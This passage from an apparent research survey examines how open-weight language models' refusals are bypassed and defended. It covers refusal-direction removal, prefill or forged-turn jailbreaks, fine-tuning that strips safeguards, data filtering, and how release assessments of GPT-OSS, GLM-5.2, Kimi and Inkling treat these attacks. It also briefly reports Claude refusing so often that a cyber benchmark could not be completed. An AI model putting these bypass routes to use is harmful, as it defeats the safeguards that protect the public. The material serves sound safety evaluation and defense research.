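In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, with a different judge, ART reduced the success rate of direction removal from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning still succeeded 77% of the time. With ART and TAR combined, fine-tuning succeeded 43% of the time and direction removal 67%. SEAM did poorly even against fine-tuning, which succeeded 73% of the time. SEAM is designed to make the model lose its other abilities when it is fine-tuned. The test didn't measure whether this happened, but the fine-tuned model could evidently still give harmful answers.

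Other defenses are meant to spoil the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction. *Decoy Direction Optimization* plants a strong false signal in the model, so that the attacker removes the decoy and leaves the real refusal mechanism in place. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) replaces the activations that lead to refusal with random stand-ins and corrects later parts of the model so that it behaves as before. After an attacker's edit, the protected Llama 3 8B scored only about 2 points higher for refusal than the unprotected one. The gain on Gemma 2 9B was nearly 15 points, but the defense reduced that model's usefulness more.

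Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, go after the information from which the attacker makes the estimate. The usual estimate compares a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. INSEP trains the model so that the two averages nearly coincide along the refusal direction. Let m_h and m_b be the average positions of harmful and harmless requests along that direction, and v_h and v_b their variances. The separation is

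d = (m_h − m_b)² / (v_h + v_b)

If the averages are 4 apart and both variances are 1, d is 16/2 = 8. If training narrows that gap to 0.2, d falls to 0.02, and the attacker can learn almost nothing from the difference.

A model could also reach a low d by ceasing to distinguish harmful requests at all, which would destroy its refusals. The training therefore minimizes a sum of four terms:

λ_d × d/d_0 + λ_r × R + λ_c × C + λ_p × P

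Here d_0 is the separation before training, and the λs are weights. R is small when the model still gives its original refusals, and C is small when it still gives its original answers to harmless requests. P is Qi and colleagues' recovery training, in which the model must refuse after a compliant opening. Brugere and colleagues drew these openings from a pool of 86 and used different ones for testing.

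The method worked as intended on Llama 3.2 1B. Afterward, the estimated refusal direction separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as guessing would. A classifier free to use another direction still separated them almost perfectly, so the model had kept the information. Removing that other direction did not restore harmful answers either.

Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP and six earlier defenses, including ART and Truong's method, against prefills and four kinds of direction removal. They used eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives harm scores from 0 to 1, which reflect how fully the answers comply with harmful requests and are not success rates. The last column shows how often the model still answered the question it was asked, for whichever model was worst affected.

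| Defense | Most effective edit, average over models | Prefills, average over models | Short fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B only | Direct answers, worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 98% |
| ART | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 67% |
| Truong's method | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 17% |
| INSEP | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 94% |

INSEP protected against edits and prefills far better than the other two methods, with modest side effects. Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score didn't change. The worst side effect was on Phi-4, which refused about 22% of harmless requests after the training. Some of the other methods' low scores came from damage to the models. In Truong's worst case, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model rarely gave a relevant answer to anything, and Llama 3.2 1B with ART claimed not to understand many harmful requests.

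The retest also shows that training against one attack may not protect a model against others. On Qwen2.5-7B, ART held the basic form of direction removal to a harm score of 0.16, but an automated tool that searches for the best edit reached 0.60. ART also made this model more vulnerable to prefills, raising that score from 0.10 to 0.30.

INSEP's prefill term, which trains against forged openings, seems to have made Qwen2.5-7B harder to edit, and this bears directly on whether resistance to forgery is moot. When Brugere and colleagues left the term out, the average harm score rose from 0.02 to 0.06 for prefills, as expected, but also from 0.06 to 0.18 across the four edits. This is only suggestive, because they tested one model with three training runs and the results varied between runs. If the result holds up, the two kinds of resistance are partly the same thing, perhaps because a model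 that can refuse at many points in a reply depends less on any single internal signal.

The prefill tests were mild, using only two forms of compliant opening, while Struppek and colleagues used a much wider range of strategies. The edits were also fairly conventional. When the attacker searched more widely for the refusal direction in Llama 3.2 1B, INSEP's worst-case harm score rose to 0.33, still well below the unprotected model's 0.80. A version trained to resist that search lowered the score to 0.13. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who uses optimization to find the most damaging direction in the defended model, which a determined operator would presumably try next.

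### Fine-tuning

A hundred steps of fine-tuning undid INSEP, leaving it with a harm score of 0.72, compared with 0.73 for the unprotected model. Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their main comparison partly because it defeats every defense about equally. That is a fair reason to leave it out of a ranking, but anyone deciding whether to rely on INSEP after a release needs to know that fine-tuning defeats it.

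Larger tests have produced the same result. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models, including five with added defenses, in nine ways. Eight of the attacks were forms of fine-tuning, and one manipulated the model's internal representations. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful one that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. This limit matters because careless fine-tuning can produce a model that complies with every request but has lost most of its knowledge.

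Every model had a worst-case harm score above 0.74, on the same 0-to-1 scale that Brugere and colleagues used. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models did no better in a more limited set of trials, where Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93. Even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more harmful, so people who adapt a model for innocent purposes can weaken its refusals by accident.

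TAR lowered the worst case for Llama 3 8B by 0.12, but the protected model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the original. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and some from answers in the wrong format. Hossain and colleagues used the weights that TAR's developers had published, so a faulty reimplementation probably doesn't explain the lost capability.

Defenses helped against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of one defense, Booster, it cut the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, no version of the two defenses they tuned kept the score below 0.82. Booster might therefore prevent some accidents, but an operator can choose a stronger attack.

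According to a review by Casper and colleagues, which Hossain and colleagues cite, developers of defenses commonly claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best defenses in independent tests have lasted several hundred.

### The cheapest remaining route

An attacker needs only one method that works. Let c_F, c_D and c_T be what it costs an operator to get a harmful answer by forging text, removing the refusal direction or fine-tuning, counting money, effort and any loss of quality. A sensible operator pays

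min(c_F, c_D, c_T)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker needs 1 unit of effort for forgery (c_F), 3 for direction removal (c_D) and 10 for fine-tuning (c_T). If a developer trains the model to resist forgery so well that c_F rises to 50, the attacker switches to direction removal and needs 3 units instead of 1. If the developer also raises c_D to 30, the attacker switches to fine-tuning and needs 10. Raising c_D and c_T but not c_F would gain the developer nothing, since the attacker could still use forgery with 1 unit of effort.

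Any open-weight model that relies on refusals to withhold what it knows therefore needs resistance to forgery. The argument from editing shows only that this resistance isn't sufficient. The same argument applies to defenses against editing, which are just as useless if a one-sentence prefill gets the same answer.

The order of difficulty also varies. A person who can run a very large model may not have the hardware to fine-tune it, and a customer of a hosting company that accepts prefills can't edit the weights at all. Unless that customer can get the model elsewhere, c_D and c_T are irrelevant and training against forgery keeps its full protective effect. An operator can also avoid most of the work of editing once someone else has edited the model and shared the result.

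Fine-tuning is the strictest limit on what refusals can achieve, since no defense tested here withstood it at full strength while leaving the model useful. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety for open-weight models will require removing the harmful knowledge itself.

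## The case for leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

If a model has never learned how to make a certain weapon, an operator can't get the instructions by forging turns or removing the refusal direction. Both attacks only make the model more likely to reveal what it has already learned. Some researchers therefore want developers to use data filtering, which removes dangerous material from the training data before the model can learn it.

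A simple condition shows where filtering can help. Let L be what the model learned in training, C the information in the conversation, and D(L ∪ C) everything the model can work out from the two together. If a harmful answer depends on a set of facts F, the model can get it right only if

F ⊆ D(L ∪ C)

that is, only if it can work out every fact in F. A forged promise to help adds no facts to C, so it can't make up for a missing one. The condition treats knowledge as all or nothing, which is too simple, but it also shows how filtering can fail. An operator can add to L by fine-tuning the model, or to C by pasting in documents. In some fields, the model may also be able to work out dangerous things from harmless ones.

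Developers can instead try to remove knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning. But Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. Later training often only hides it, and a little fine-tuning brings it back.

### How a filter works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. Other public studies from around that time used models with fewer than 2 billion. The filter targeted "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. It worked as follows:

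1. A language model read 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics and listed their key terms, such as "pathogen".
2. A program searched every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stayed in the training data, which settled about 92% of cases cheaply.
3. A small classifier read each of the other documents and estimated the probability that it contained the unwanted knowledge. The researchers had trained the classifier on about 198,000 labeled documents, including ordinary biology texts.
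4. The program removed documents that scored above a chosen threshold.
5. The researchers trained a new model on the remaining text and repeated a little of it, so that the model saw as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as the training itself.

A filter can miss dangerous documents or remove harmless ones, and both mistakes matter at this scale. Suppose a collection contains 100,000 dangerous documents and 100 million harmless ones. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous documents still leaves 1,000 for the model to learn from, and if it removes 1% of the harmless ones, it discards a million.

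O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. For most of training, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document with at least two listed terms, about 8% of the total. One of their models used the classifier for the last 50 billion of its 550 billion training tokens, which cut the share removed in that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%.

### What the filtered models knew

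O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, against 25% for guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which they gave the model each answer separately and compared the probabilities it assigned.

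The filtered models scored at about chance on the harder version. On the multiple-choice version they scored lower than the unfiltered model, though circuit breakers, the defense that scrambles a model's activations, lowered the score further. Filtering caused no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text could still have effects that standard tests miss.

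They also tried training models on false information about the same topics. They had Claude write incorrect versions of the 24,453 documents that had supplied the filter's key terms, and added these to the last stage of training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the test scores, perhaps because the false documents still taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

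### Teaching the model what it missed

The main test of whether filtering suits open weights was a fine-tuning attack. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. It took only 100 steps to undo INSEP, the defense against direction removal. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly disabled circuit breakers.

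Removing refusals is easier than restoring missing knowledge because the attacker only has to change whether the model answers, and a few examples can do that for many subjects at once. An attacker who wants to restore knowledge has to teach the model the facts, and training it on one virus doesn't teach it much about another.

This resistance has limits, however. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, and O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms. Someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data, and note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create. Truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble.

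That obstacle is smaller when the missing material is public. The filter removed text that came from the web, so much of it is presumably still online, and an expert could collect it again. O'Brien and colleagues kept their copy of the removed text private as a precaution.

The attacks tested also set only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. One attack that altered the models' internal activations worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but failed on the harder version.

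### Supplying the facts in the conversation

An operator may not need to teach the model the missing information, because they can put it in the conversation. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The questions were hard for a nonexpert to answer without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts.

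Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstracts. But no combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents, and an operator can do both. On a hosted service, a filtered model's ability to use supplied documents can be useful, because the provider could let only trusted users connect the model to a database of the removed material. With downloaded weights, anyone can build such a database, including people developing weapons.

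O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the documents could also read them, so a filtered model may add little. This is convincing for their test questions, whose answers appear in the abstracts, but less so for an attacker who wants help combining fifty papers or working out why an experiment failed. They tested only small models, and only on looking up answers, so we don't know how much a strong filtered model could do with a large collection of papers.

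The attacker must still find and recognize the right papers. A model trained on the subject would do much of that work for them. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't know what to look for, and much less against experts.

### Which knowledge can be filtered out

The results for larger models are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's study of what gpt-oss could do at worst, and report that filtering was ineffective in that model. They suggest that the outcome may depend on the details of the filtering. It is hard to find out which details matter, because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing power the filtering used.

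The filter may have missed too much, or a more capable model may be better at working out what it was not shown. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models, which can learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports some encouraging evidence for a method that filters individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, the method slowed learning about medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing power, and the effect grew with model size. But gpt-oss-120b is more than 60 times as large, so the trend may not extend that far.

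The subject matters as well as the size of the model. In Casper and colleagues' reading of the research, removing an entire field of science or engineering gives lasting protection, while removing a niche scientific topic does not. One likely reason is that the neighboring material remains and contains much of the same information. (Casper and O'Brien led both this survey and *Deep Ignorance*, so the survey is not an independent judgment of that study.)

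Filtering also does little about behavior that needs no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune for harm than unfiltered ones, and examples in the prompt could still elicit harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise facts because they come from a small part of the training data, while a tendency such as toxicity can arise without such facts. A model that can write a polite letter from a bank already has most of what it needs to write a fraudulent one. Forged turns would therefore remain mostly effective at eliciting fraud and hate speech after filtering.

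Thinking Machines Lab, which makes the open-weight model Inkling, is interested in whether developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company names filtering data before training and intervening later as possible methods, and calls the matter an active research question. It limits the question to capabilities that depend on specialized knowledge, but its main example of misuse is hacking, which depends much less on such knowledge than biological weapons do.

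### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

A recent release shows how hard it is to remove hacking skill from a model that is good at programming. On October 24, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the announcement as a launch post rather than a technical report. Moonshot promised to release the weights by November 4, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5 that they were on Hugging Face.

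According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed the cyber material it found in two stages of training but kept general programming. One stage was mid-training, a late stage in which developers add more specialized text. The other was reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and gets rewards for success.

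The company measured the effect on its own test, xdev-bench-hard. kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro* says the test uses recently discovered flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel. The table also includes scores from IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* on two other hacking tests. A dash means neither article gives a score.

| Model | xdev-bench-hard | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
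|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without filtering | 90.5% | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 54.4 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100 | 42.4 |

The filtered version failed on twice as many tasks as the unfiltered one (19.0% against 9.5%), but it kept most of the improvement over K3. Without filtering, the score rose by

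90.5 − 33.3 = 57.2 points

and with filtering it rose by

81.0 − 33.3 = 47.7 points

which is 83% as much. Moonshot explains the growth in hacking skill by the cyber material in its training. Its own figures suggest that this material accounts for only a small part of the growth, unless a lot of it slipped through the filter.

The Indian Express noted at the launch that nobody had independently verified these results. Now that the weights are public, outsiders can test the released model, but they would also need the unfiltered version to measure the effect of the filtering.

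Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that push hacking ability beyond the existing frontier, which is more modest than making the model harmless. On the company's own test, filtering lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above that of DeepSeek's model to below it. But even K3, which scored 33.3%, could carry out some attacks. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3 reached step 17 of a simulated 32-step attack on average and completed it in one of ten attempts. NIST concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems without human help once someone gives it network access, although the simulation had no active defenders.

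### Why hacking skill is hard to leave out

Suppose a programmer wants to know why a program crashes when a file name is too long. They read the code and work out what it does with input its author didn't expect. Someone looking for a security flaw starts the same way. A filter can remove articles about attacks, but it can't remove this kind of reasoning without making the model worse at ordinary programming.

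Kimi's results fit this explanation. The training that produced K3.1 Pro also raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of realistic command-line tasks, from 13% to 65.7%, according to kv.by. Because xdev-bench-hard uses recently discovered flaws, a model probably has to find many of them by reading code instead of remembering them. Under the condition above, the attack can be in D(L ∪ C) even if nobody put it in L.

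Specialist biology depends on the results of particular experiments more often than programming does. A model that has never read about an experiment, or anything close to it, usually can't work out the result by general reasoning. Most people never need those results, so a developer can remove the papers that report them from the training data with little effect on ordinary users. Removing programming material, by contrast, would ruin one of the main uses of a language model.

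But K3.1 Pro is only a partial test of filtering out cyber knowledge. Moonshot built it by training K3 further, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking in its original training. Filtering from the beginning, as in *Deep Ignorance*, might achieve more. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering can limit harmful skills that are closely tied to useful ones, as offensive hacking is to defending computers.

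Restoring what Moonshot removed is probably easier than teaching a filtered model biology, because fine-tuning would only have to sharpen a skill the model already has. Search tools could also supply published descriptions of a flaw. The model's size is a bigger obstacle for many attackers. The full weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, and according to IT之家, a single machine with consumer graphics cards has almost no chance of running them. That keeps out individuals with ordinary computers, but not well-funded groups or people who rent hardware.

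An operator can easily bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When they started its answer with the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

These rates measure how often the model helps, which filtering isn't meant to change, and as with other prefill results, a detailed answer may still be wrong. So we can't tell from the 99.4% whether Moonshot's filtering made the model's help with cyberattacks less useful. The press reports mention only the removal of cyber data, so an operator who forges an opening can probably get whatever the model knows about chemical and biological attacks.

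## What release assessments assume about safeguards

Kimi K3.1 Pro looks safe if an assessor makes only direct requests, but unsafe if the assessor adds a prefill. Two assessors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the danger of releasing the same weights, depending on what they try and which safeguards they leave on.

### Three test conditions

An assessor can test the hosted product, the bare weights or modified weights. Each condition answers a different question.

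| Condition | What the assessor tests | Question it answers | Where forged turns would show up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted product | The model behind the developer's filters and account controls | What can a customer get from the developer's service? | Only if the service lets customers write assistant turns or prefills |
| Bare weights | The model with its refusals intact and no filters | What can an operator get without changing the weights? | Directly, if the assessor tries them |
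| Modified weights | The model after someone has removed its refusals and trained it further on a dangerous subject | What is the most a determined operator could get? | Hardly at all, since few refusals remain to get around |

Some simple algebra shows how much the choice matters. Let ρ be the share of dangerous questions that a model refuses, and q the share it would answer correctly if it never refused. If it refuses easy and hard questions equally often, its score with refusals intact is

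(1 − ρ) × q

Suppose two models each get 60% of the questions right when they answer, but one refuses 95% of the questions and the other refuses 5%. With refusals intact, they score 3% and 57%, so the first looks far safer. If an operator removes the refusals without damaging the models, both score 60%.

Further training may also raise q to some higher value q′. The total gain from modifying the weights is then

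q′ − (1 − ρ) × q = ρ × q + (q′ − q)

The term ρ × q is correct help that the model was withholding, and q′ − q is ability that the operator added. A forged turn elicits the withheld help, so training against forged turns can lower the score of the bare weights under attack. Such training can't lower the score of the modified weights, because the assessor has already removed the refusals. Data filtering can lower both scores, because it reduces q.

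### OpenAI's study of GPT-OSS

Before OpenAI released GPT-OSS in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tested modified versions of its weights (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They criticize the usual practice of reporting how often an open-weight model refuses unsafe requests, because it covers only the released version, which a determined attacker can fine-tune to behave differently.

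OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who can't train a model like GPT-OSS from scratch but has technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of over a million dollars. They took the attacker's role themselves, using OpenAI's training software on the larger model, GPT-OSS 120B.

They first removed the model's refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. They then trained one version for biology and one for hacking.

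The biology version learned to search the web while it reasoned and trained on a mix of public and internal biology data. Compared with human experts, it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into real protocols for GPT-OSS to find.

One test, Gryphon Free Response, asks long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the modified model scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20%. Anyone who tested the released model only with direct requests would have recorded no ability. However, the modified model still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols.

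The researchers compared the modified GPT-OSS with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. GPT-OSS scored one point higher on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. The two models scored about the same on average on four further tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit.

On the hacking tests, by contrast, removing refusals gained nothing, because the original GPT-OSS never refused and ρ was therefore 0. Training on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string, raised the score on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute these results mostly to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early. The model had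 already had a lot of training on such skills.

The study also gives evidence about data filtering, the one safeguard in GPT-OSS that remains after its refusals are removed. OpenAI had filtered the training data for dangerous biology and roughly halved several biology datasets. Its model o4-mini is about as capable in general but didn't have its biology data cut this way. With its refusals also removed, o4-mini did about as well on biology as GPT-OSS. The halving therefore had no visible effect, which matches what Casper and colleagues report about GPT-OSS. The halving was also much milder than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

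### How the results supported release

According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI used the study to answer two questions, one of which was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to "High" capability. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach this level in biology, chemistry or hacking.

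The other question was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the released version of GPT-OSS, tested without web browsing. The modified version was generally the most capable open model, though often by a small margin. On TroubleshootingBench, which uses laboratory protocols that aren't online, both versions clearly beat the other open models.

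Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rival open models, which could probably have scored higher if they had. The comparison therefore overstates how dangerous GPT-OSS was relative to its rivals, which strengthens the case that it added little risk.

The name "worst case" still slightly overstates what was tested. The researchers used fairly simple tools and small datasets, and they didn't pretrain the model further on the documents that had been filtered out, which they say might have helped. Someone with better data might therefore make the model more capable, although few attackers could match OpenAI at training it. OpenAI also ran most of the tests itself and set the threshold that the model had to stay below.

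OpenAI didn't rely on refusals when it assessed the biology and hacking risks of releasing GPT-OSS. It measured what the model could do without them, so later discoveries about how easily they fail, including the success of prefills, don't undermine its decision in those fields. The study didn't cover fraud or hate speech, so it doesn't offer the same reassurance there.

### GLM-5.2 with its refusals intact

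The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, mostly tests bare weights. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese company's model and ran it on its own servers. It tested the model only with its trained refusals intact.

To compare abilities, CAISI tested most of the American comparison models without their external filters but with their trained refusals intact, which puts a closed model in nearly the same condition as an open-weight model run without filters. To compare safeguards, it turned on the American models' filters and gave the Chinese models none, as if someone were running them independently.

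That second comparison is between a hosted product and bare weights. It fairly reflects what an attacker would face in each case, but it can't show whether Z.ai did a worse job than American companies of training its model to refuse, because some of the difference may come from the filters.

GLM-5.2's behavior depended on how a request was framed. It refused most of the 30 clearly malicious cyber requests CAISI gave it, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that required it to develop a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) and came without an overtly malicious explanation. Each of these tasks could run for 300 turns. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

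CAISI describes GLM-5.2 as moderately robust to the jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed. This is weak evidence about the robustness of the bare weights, because each malicious cyber request was a single user message and the jailbreaks worked through the prompt. CAISI reports no test with a prefill or a forged history, although it ran the model itself and could have written both.

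A test with prefills might have changed the result greatly, since prefills raised the success rate of attacks on GLM-4.7, an earlier model in the same series, from 16% to 96%. GLM-5.2 may be better trained, but its resistance to prompt jailbreaks doesn't show that it is.

CAISI rightly calls its safeguard results a lower bound, because an operator can remove the refusals. But a lower bound is useful only if it's reasonably close to the true figure. It may be close for exploit development, since GLM-5.2 refused nothing there and only further training could raise its score. For the biology questions that GLM-5.2 refused, CAISI's results don't show how much accurate help it could have given.

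The nonprofit SaferAI found fewer refusals in the same model. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relies on TechCrunch's reporting. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it.

The two findings on GLM-5.2 could both be right if most of SaferAI's tasks were technical and had no stated harmful purpose. CAISI also saw no refusals on tasks of that kind.

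SaferAI's trouble with Claude also shows why an assessor needs to turn off safeguards to compare abilities. When Claude's refusals leave a test unfinished, we learn that its safeguards worked, but little about its hacking skill. SaferAI still judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on cyber and biology tasks. We can't tell from the press account how it handled Claude's refusals in that comparison.

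The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had little trouble with refusals either. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, where the solver works out how a program functions without its source code. When it refused, AISI asked again a few times. AISI says it probably underestimated the models' maximum abilities slightly because it didn't make special efforts to draw them out.

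### Kimi K3 days before its release

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23.

The two institutes could run only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted. In the simulated network attack, K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. ExploitBench is a set of 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The most serious result on these tasks lets an attacker run any code on the target. The strongest models achieved this on an average of 20 tasks, and K3 never did.

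The American models had their external filters off, while K3 ran with whatever safeguards Moonshot had given it. This would have biased the comparison if those safeguards had held K3 back, but they didn't prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks. For these tasks, removing the safeguards wouldn't have helped an attacker much, whether they were in the weights or in Moonshot's service.

The institutes report no attempt to edit or fine-tune K3, and they may not have been able to, because they were testing it before the planned release of the weights. Their results therefore describe what K3 could do as Moonshot had trained it. An operator who trained it further on hacking might get better results. OpenAI's experience with GPT-OSS suggests that the gain could be small if a model's main weaknesses are general, but we can't be confident that K3's were.

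The assessment gave defenders an estimate of what would soon be available, but did not address whether Moonshot should release the weights. TechInformed later reported that Moonshot had released them.

### Inkling with and without refusals

Thinking Machines Lab tested its model Inkling before releasing the weights on July 15, 2026. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes tests of how well the model refuses harmful requests. It also describes separate tests on "refusal-suppressed variants", which estimate what the model could do in weapons and hacking without its safeguards. The company also ran a fine-tuning study to find the model's worst-case abilities.

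Four outside organizations tested Inkling early. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the model treats vulnerable users. FAR.AI, where Struppek and his colleagues ran their prefill study, tested whether it would give dangerous help with weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage.

Thinking Machines Lab didn't regard Inkling as one of the most capable models, so it mainly asked whether releasing the weights would add material risk beyond existing open models. It also asked whether the model's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customizing it, would make dangerous abilities easier to use. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

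Thinking Machines Lab's published account gives much less detail about the worst-case tests than OpenAI's does. We don't know how long the fine-tuning lasted, what data it used or how the modified model scored. The two companies used similar methods and reached similar conclusions, but the missing detail makes it harder for outsiders to judge how much effort Thinking Machines Lab put into drawing out Inkling's abilities.

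The refusal scores in the model card illustrate what tests on unmodified models can miss. All nine models compared, including open models from several companies as well as Claude and GPT, scored between 98.0% and 99.8% on StrongREJECT, a common set of harmful requests. Those scores don't mean the problem is solved, because on the adversarial part of another test, FORTRESS, scores ranged from 36% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 96% for Claude Fable 5, with Inkling at 78%.

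The card acknowledges that Inkling sometimes goes along with role-play or indirect requests on harmful topics. It recommends that businesses add filters such as Llama Guard, a separate model that screens inputs and outputs. Because these filters are optional, the company couldn't count them in favor of release, so its conclusion about the weights needed support from the tests without refusals.

### Forged turns in the assessments

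The table compares the assessments. In the forged-turns column, "none reported" means that the published account gives no result for such a test.

| Assessment | Safeguards on | Weight editing | Forged turns | Role in the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-OSS | Data filtering; refusals removed | Refusal removal and training in biology and hacking | None reported | Contributed to OpenAI's decision to release |
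| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Trained refusals | None | None reported | None, since the weights were already public |
| SaferAI, GLM-5.2 | The model's own refusals, as far as press reports show | None reported | None reported | None, since the weights were already public |
| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 | Moonshot's safeguards | None reported | None reported | No stated role; Moonshot had already set a date |
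| Thinking Machines Lab, Inkling | Refusals on in some tests and suppressed in others | Refusal suppression and fine-tuning | None reported | Supported the company's decision to release |

OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab had a good reason not to say much about forged turns, because they measured the model without refusals, which should reveal most of what someone could obtain with a forged turn. The omission is more serious when the assessor leaves refusals on and doesn't edit the weights, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, because a forged turn is then the easiest way to find out whether the model has capabilities that the test missed because it refused.

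It could also improve a test of modified weights. Suppose an assessor measures how much accurate, harmful help a model gives under forgery, refusal removal and fine-tuning, and calls the results s_F, s_R and s_T. The best estimate of what an operator can get is

max(s_F, s_R, s_T)

This estimate is a lower bound, because the operator may know a better method. Adding another method to the comparison can raise it but never lower it.

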